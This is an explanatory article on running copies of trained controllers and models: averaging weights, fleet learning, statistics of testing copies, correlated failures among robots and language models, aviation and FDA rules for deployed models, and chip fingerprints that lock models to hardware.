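The copies need a common starting point because the weight at each position in the file must do roughly the same job in every copy for averaging to work. For example, averaging the one-weight robot that turns right at a wall with the one that turns left gives a weight of 0, which sends the robot straight into the wall. Copies of one trained controller don't have this problem at first, but they can develop it if they train separately for too long. Sending the averaged weights back to the copies after each round keeps their weights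 similar.

Averaging also causes errors when each unit has fitted its weights to its own hardware, because it removes the individual corrections. In the earlier example of analogue calibration, an output of 1 required a weight of 0.952 on a unit with a mismatch of +5% and 1.053 on a unit with −5%. With the average weight of 1.003, the units output 1.053 and 0.952, so both are about 5% wrong again.

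The units can pool what they learned about the task. If the correct output changes from 1 to 1.2, the two units learn weights of 1.143 and 1.263, which average 1.203. An engineer could send that value to both units and recalibrate each one. This works because the weight has nearly the same effect in both. In a disordered device such as the gold-particle network, the same control voltage may have quite different effects in two patches, so an average would probably be useless. Such devices could still share examples of inputs and good outputs, and each could learn its own settings from them.

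### Ninety-six robots and one policy

The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also share examples instead of averaging their updates. All the robots working on a task use one policy, though some may be running an older version. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches successful attempts, including those by other robots, for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on the actions the robots took in those moments, and sends the updated policy to the fleet.

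The researchers tested the results on two robots that had not supplied any training data, with 60 trials on each. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The largest fleet packed a phone and its accessories into a box, which took two to three minutes. Its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

Learning from small fleets sometimes made the policy worse. With eight robots, success on phone packing and stool assembly fell below the starting level. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have produced enough varied successes to match the failures. In an earlier training stage, when people corrected the robots' actions, learning from a single robot could also lower success on the three harder tasks, perhaps because the policy fitted one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits too closely.

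Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much data as 16. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. It does show that one policy can work well on robots that weren't used to train it, which would be difficult if robots of this model differed greatly.

### What a test of one copy shows about the rest

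If the weights are frozen and every machine runs them identically, testing one copy on an input shows how every copy would respond to it. The copies must also have the same memory and current state, and their arithmetic must match to the last digit wherever a decision is close. An engineer with 30 such robots can give each one a different set of 100 test inputs and count all 3,000 results as evidence about every robot. Once the copies start to learn separately, the old results gradually stop applying.

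For units that vary, such as analogue chips or robot bodies, the tested units are only a sample. Suppose a share p of all units would fail a certain test. The probability that n randomly chosen units all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is 9.5%, the probability that all 30 units pass is 5%. Thirty passes with no failures are therefore still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one unit in ten.

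| Tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Repeating the test on the same unit doesn't help much with this question. The 120 trials of the phone-packing policy give a fairly precise success rate for two robots, but two is a very small sample. The units also have to be chosen at random from those that will be in use, because thirty chips from one production lot may be more alike than the chips a customer will receive over several years.

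If an engineer retrains the controller, she has to test the training procedure, and the counts in the table then refer to training runs. One good run is weak evidence that the next will be good, since networks that differ only in their seeds can score almost equally on an ordinary test and very differently on an unusual one. Even ten good runs are consistent with a 26% failure rate in later runs. If she can save the weights, it usually takes less work to test one result thoroughly and copy it than to show that every future run would be good.

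### One fault in a thousand robots

Identical copies are easy to test, but their faults are dangerous because every copy shares them. If 1,000 robots run identical controllers with a fault that a certain road sign triggers, all of them will fail at that sign. If the controllers vary and each has a 1% chance of failing there, about ten robots will fail.

This comparison assumes that the identical controllers have the fault. Before anyone knows whether they do, the fair comparison gives both fleets a 1% chance of failure per robot. The average number of failures is then ten for either fleet, but the identical robots have a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000. If the failures of any two robots have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number that fail is

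√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ))

| Correlation between failures | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the number of failures ten times as variable as it would be if the robots failed independently. Whether this matters depends on whether the harm grows in proportion to the number of failures. If each failure breaks one wheel, the average damage is the same for both fleets. If ten failures are a nuisance but 1,000 would leave a city without ambulances, the identical fleet is much riskier.

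Identical copies also give no protection when controllers vote. Suppose three controllers each have a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. Three identical controllers with the same input are all wrong together, so the error rate stays at 1%. (Voting can still catch a mercurial chip, because the physical fault affects only one of the copies.)

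However, identical copies are easier to repair. Once an engineer finds the fault in one robot, she knows that all 1,000 have it and can send them the same corrected file. With 1,000 different controllers, she would have to find out which ones fail and perhaps why each one does.

Even so, the people who choose controllers may choose too little variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan on what researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than a variety of less accurate rules would, because everyone's mistakes coincide.

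### How far separate models fail together

Training 1,000 controllers separately doesn't make their failures independent. The disagreement rates that Summers and Dinneen measured imply that when one of their image networks got an image wrong, a network trained from another seed also got it wrong nearly half the time or more. If the mistakes had been independent, this would have happened about 10% of the time.

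Models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This measure excludes agreement on right answers.

| Set of models | Number of models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
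| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same basic architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. An engineer who buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore not get independent mistakes. Some of this effect may come from the tests, though, because if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share an error.

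Kim and colleagues then simulated companies that use language models to choose whom to interview. Each company interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the companies shared one ranking, 75% would get none. Shared error does not account for all of the 20%, because some applicants suit the job better than others.

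Using one model to check another can hide faults they share. When Kim and colleagues had a language model mark other models' answers, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Scores were often inflated more for models from the same developer as the marking model.

Copies of a single model aren't always perfectly correlated in practice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theoretical concern as one in which institutions that use the same model have perfectly correlated errors. But language models often choose words at random, and two copies may receive different instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as N correlated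 ones is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for ten agents is about 1.4. The result ranged from 1.2 for a Mistral model to 1.6 for a Llama model. A simulated market of ten such agents was right on 67.6% of questions, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent achieved alone.

A high correlation doesn't prove that models have the same internal flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree more often than expected by chance because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two controllers are always right on easy inputs and right 60% of the time on hard ones, and half of all inputs are hard. Each is wrong on 20% of inputs overall, so if their mistakes were independent across all inputs, both would be wrong on 4%. Both are actually wrong on 8%, even though their mistakes on the hard inputs are independent.

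A baseline that accounts for difficulty helps a researcher find out why models agree. A fleet owner is concerned about all her robots stopping at once, whatever the reason, and a foggy morning that is hard for every controller can cause that.

Separately trained robot controllers could share faults for similar reasons. They may learn in the same simulator, which leaves out wheel slip, or from the same recordings, which contain no glass doors. If they use the same type of infrared sensor, they may all miss the same black wall. Changing the random seed alters none of this. To make their failures more independent, an engineer would have to vary the sensors, training data or design method, and then measure whether the failures had become less correlated.

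### What regulators ask about a deployed model

Safety rules for aircraft and medical devices have to account for differences between the model a company trained and the one people use. A company may train a network with 32-bit numbers on a large computer, then round the weights to eight bits to fit on a small chip. Rounding can change the network's outputs, so test results for the original may not fully apply to the rounded version.

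The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Engineers call the deployed version of a model the inference model. *CoDANN II* (2021), an earlier study by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes a development process with one check after training and another after engineers put the model on its final platform. That process came from the first CoDANN report.

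Issue 02 also sets out what a developer should do when reusing an approved model. Moving the model to a new inference platform, which can include a change of hardware or software architecture, doesn't normally require new data or training, and the developer can rely on most of the earlier evidence about both. But all eleven listed objectives for implementing the model apply again. Even a ready-made model supplied with an inference version already verified on a platform has to meet six of them.

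The guidance also covers changes in the model's operating environment or task. A function approved for one airport may need new approval for another, and a model that detects aircraft needs further work before it can detect drones. For a new airport, the developer has to check how far conditions differ and repeat much of the work on data and verification, even if the weights stay the same. The guidance's list of changes doesn't include installing an approved model in another unit of the same platform.

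These objectives are not yet binding rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present. Comments were open until 12 August. EASA is also working on formal rules, and published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its conference paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). According to EASA, the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on this proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

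The conference paper also recommends asking how an operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It lists configuration control (keeping track of exactly which version is in use) as part of the evidence that a system is safe. Configuration control would be much harder in a fleet of robots that learn separately, because each robot would soon have its own version.

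The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices whose software will change after approval. The agency issued the current version in August 2025 in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

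For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that reads heart scans whenever hospitals adopt a new type of scanner. Its plan could specify the training procedure, a fixed set of test scans and the lowest acceptable score. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application, though other changes may still need one. The FDA would judge the procedure before anyone knows what weights it will produce, so the test for each new model has to be good. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

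### Using the differences between chips on purpose

Variation between devices makes a controller harder to copy, but it can help identify a chip. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, 2025) describes how a particular input to the device produces a response from which engineers can derive a cryptographic key.

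One common type uses ordinary digital memory called SRAM. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program has written to it. Slight differences between the cell's transistors usually tip it the same way, but the pattern of cells varies from chip to chip. If an engineer records 256 cells and 5% of them give a different value on a later reading, the same chip will differ from its record in about 13 places, while another chip will differ in about 128. The engineer can easily tell them apart, and an error-correcting code can turn the slightly noisy pattern into the same key each time.

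The key can bind a model to one chip. The owner encrypts the weights with the key, and the chip regenerates it whenever it needs to read them. A thief can copy the encrypted file exactly, but a second chip will produce the wrong key and be unable to decrypt it. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) notes that ordinary encryption requires the device to store a secret key, whereas a PUF doesn't. It examines PUFs that run as software on unmodified commercial hardware, so manufacturers wouldn't have to add special circuits.

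*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes ways to lock a model to a type of device or to a single chip. Small differences in how devices round floating-point numbers can identify a type of device, because units of the same type share them. An SRAM fingerprint can identify an individual chip.

Device fingerprints may also help trace a model copied by imitation. In *PDF* (2026), researchers slightly altered a teacher model's output scores according to the fingerprint of the device running it. A student model trained on those outputs picked up the pattern, so the owner could identify the device the thief had copied from. The researchers used simulated fingerprints in their tests and plan to try the method on real chips.

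The name "unclonable" refers to the physical pattern on a chip, not to the weights. An owner who keeps the original file can encrypt it again for any number of other chips. A thief who breaks the protection and recovers the weights can also copy them like any other file, and *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes a successful attack on one such scheme.
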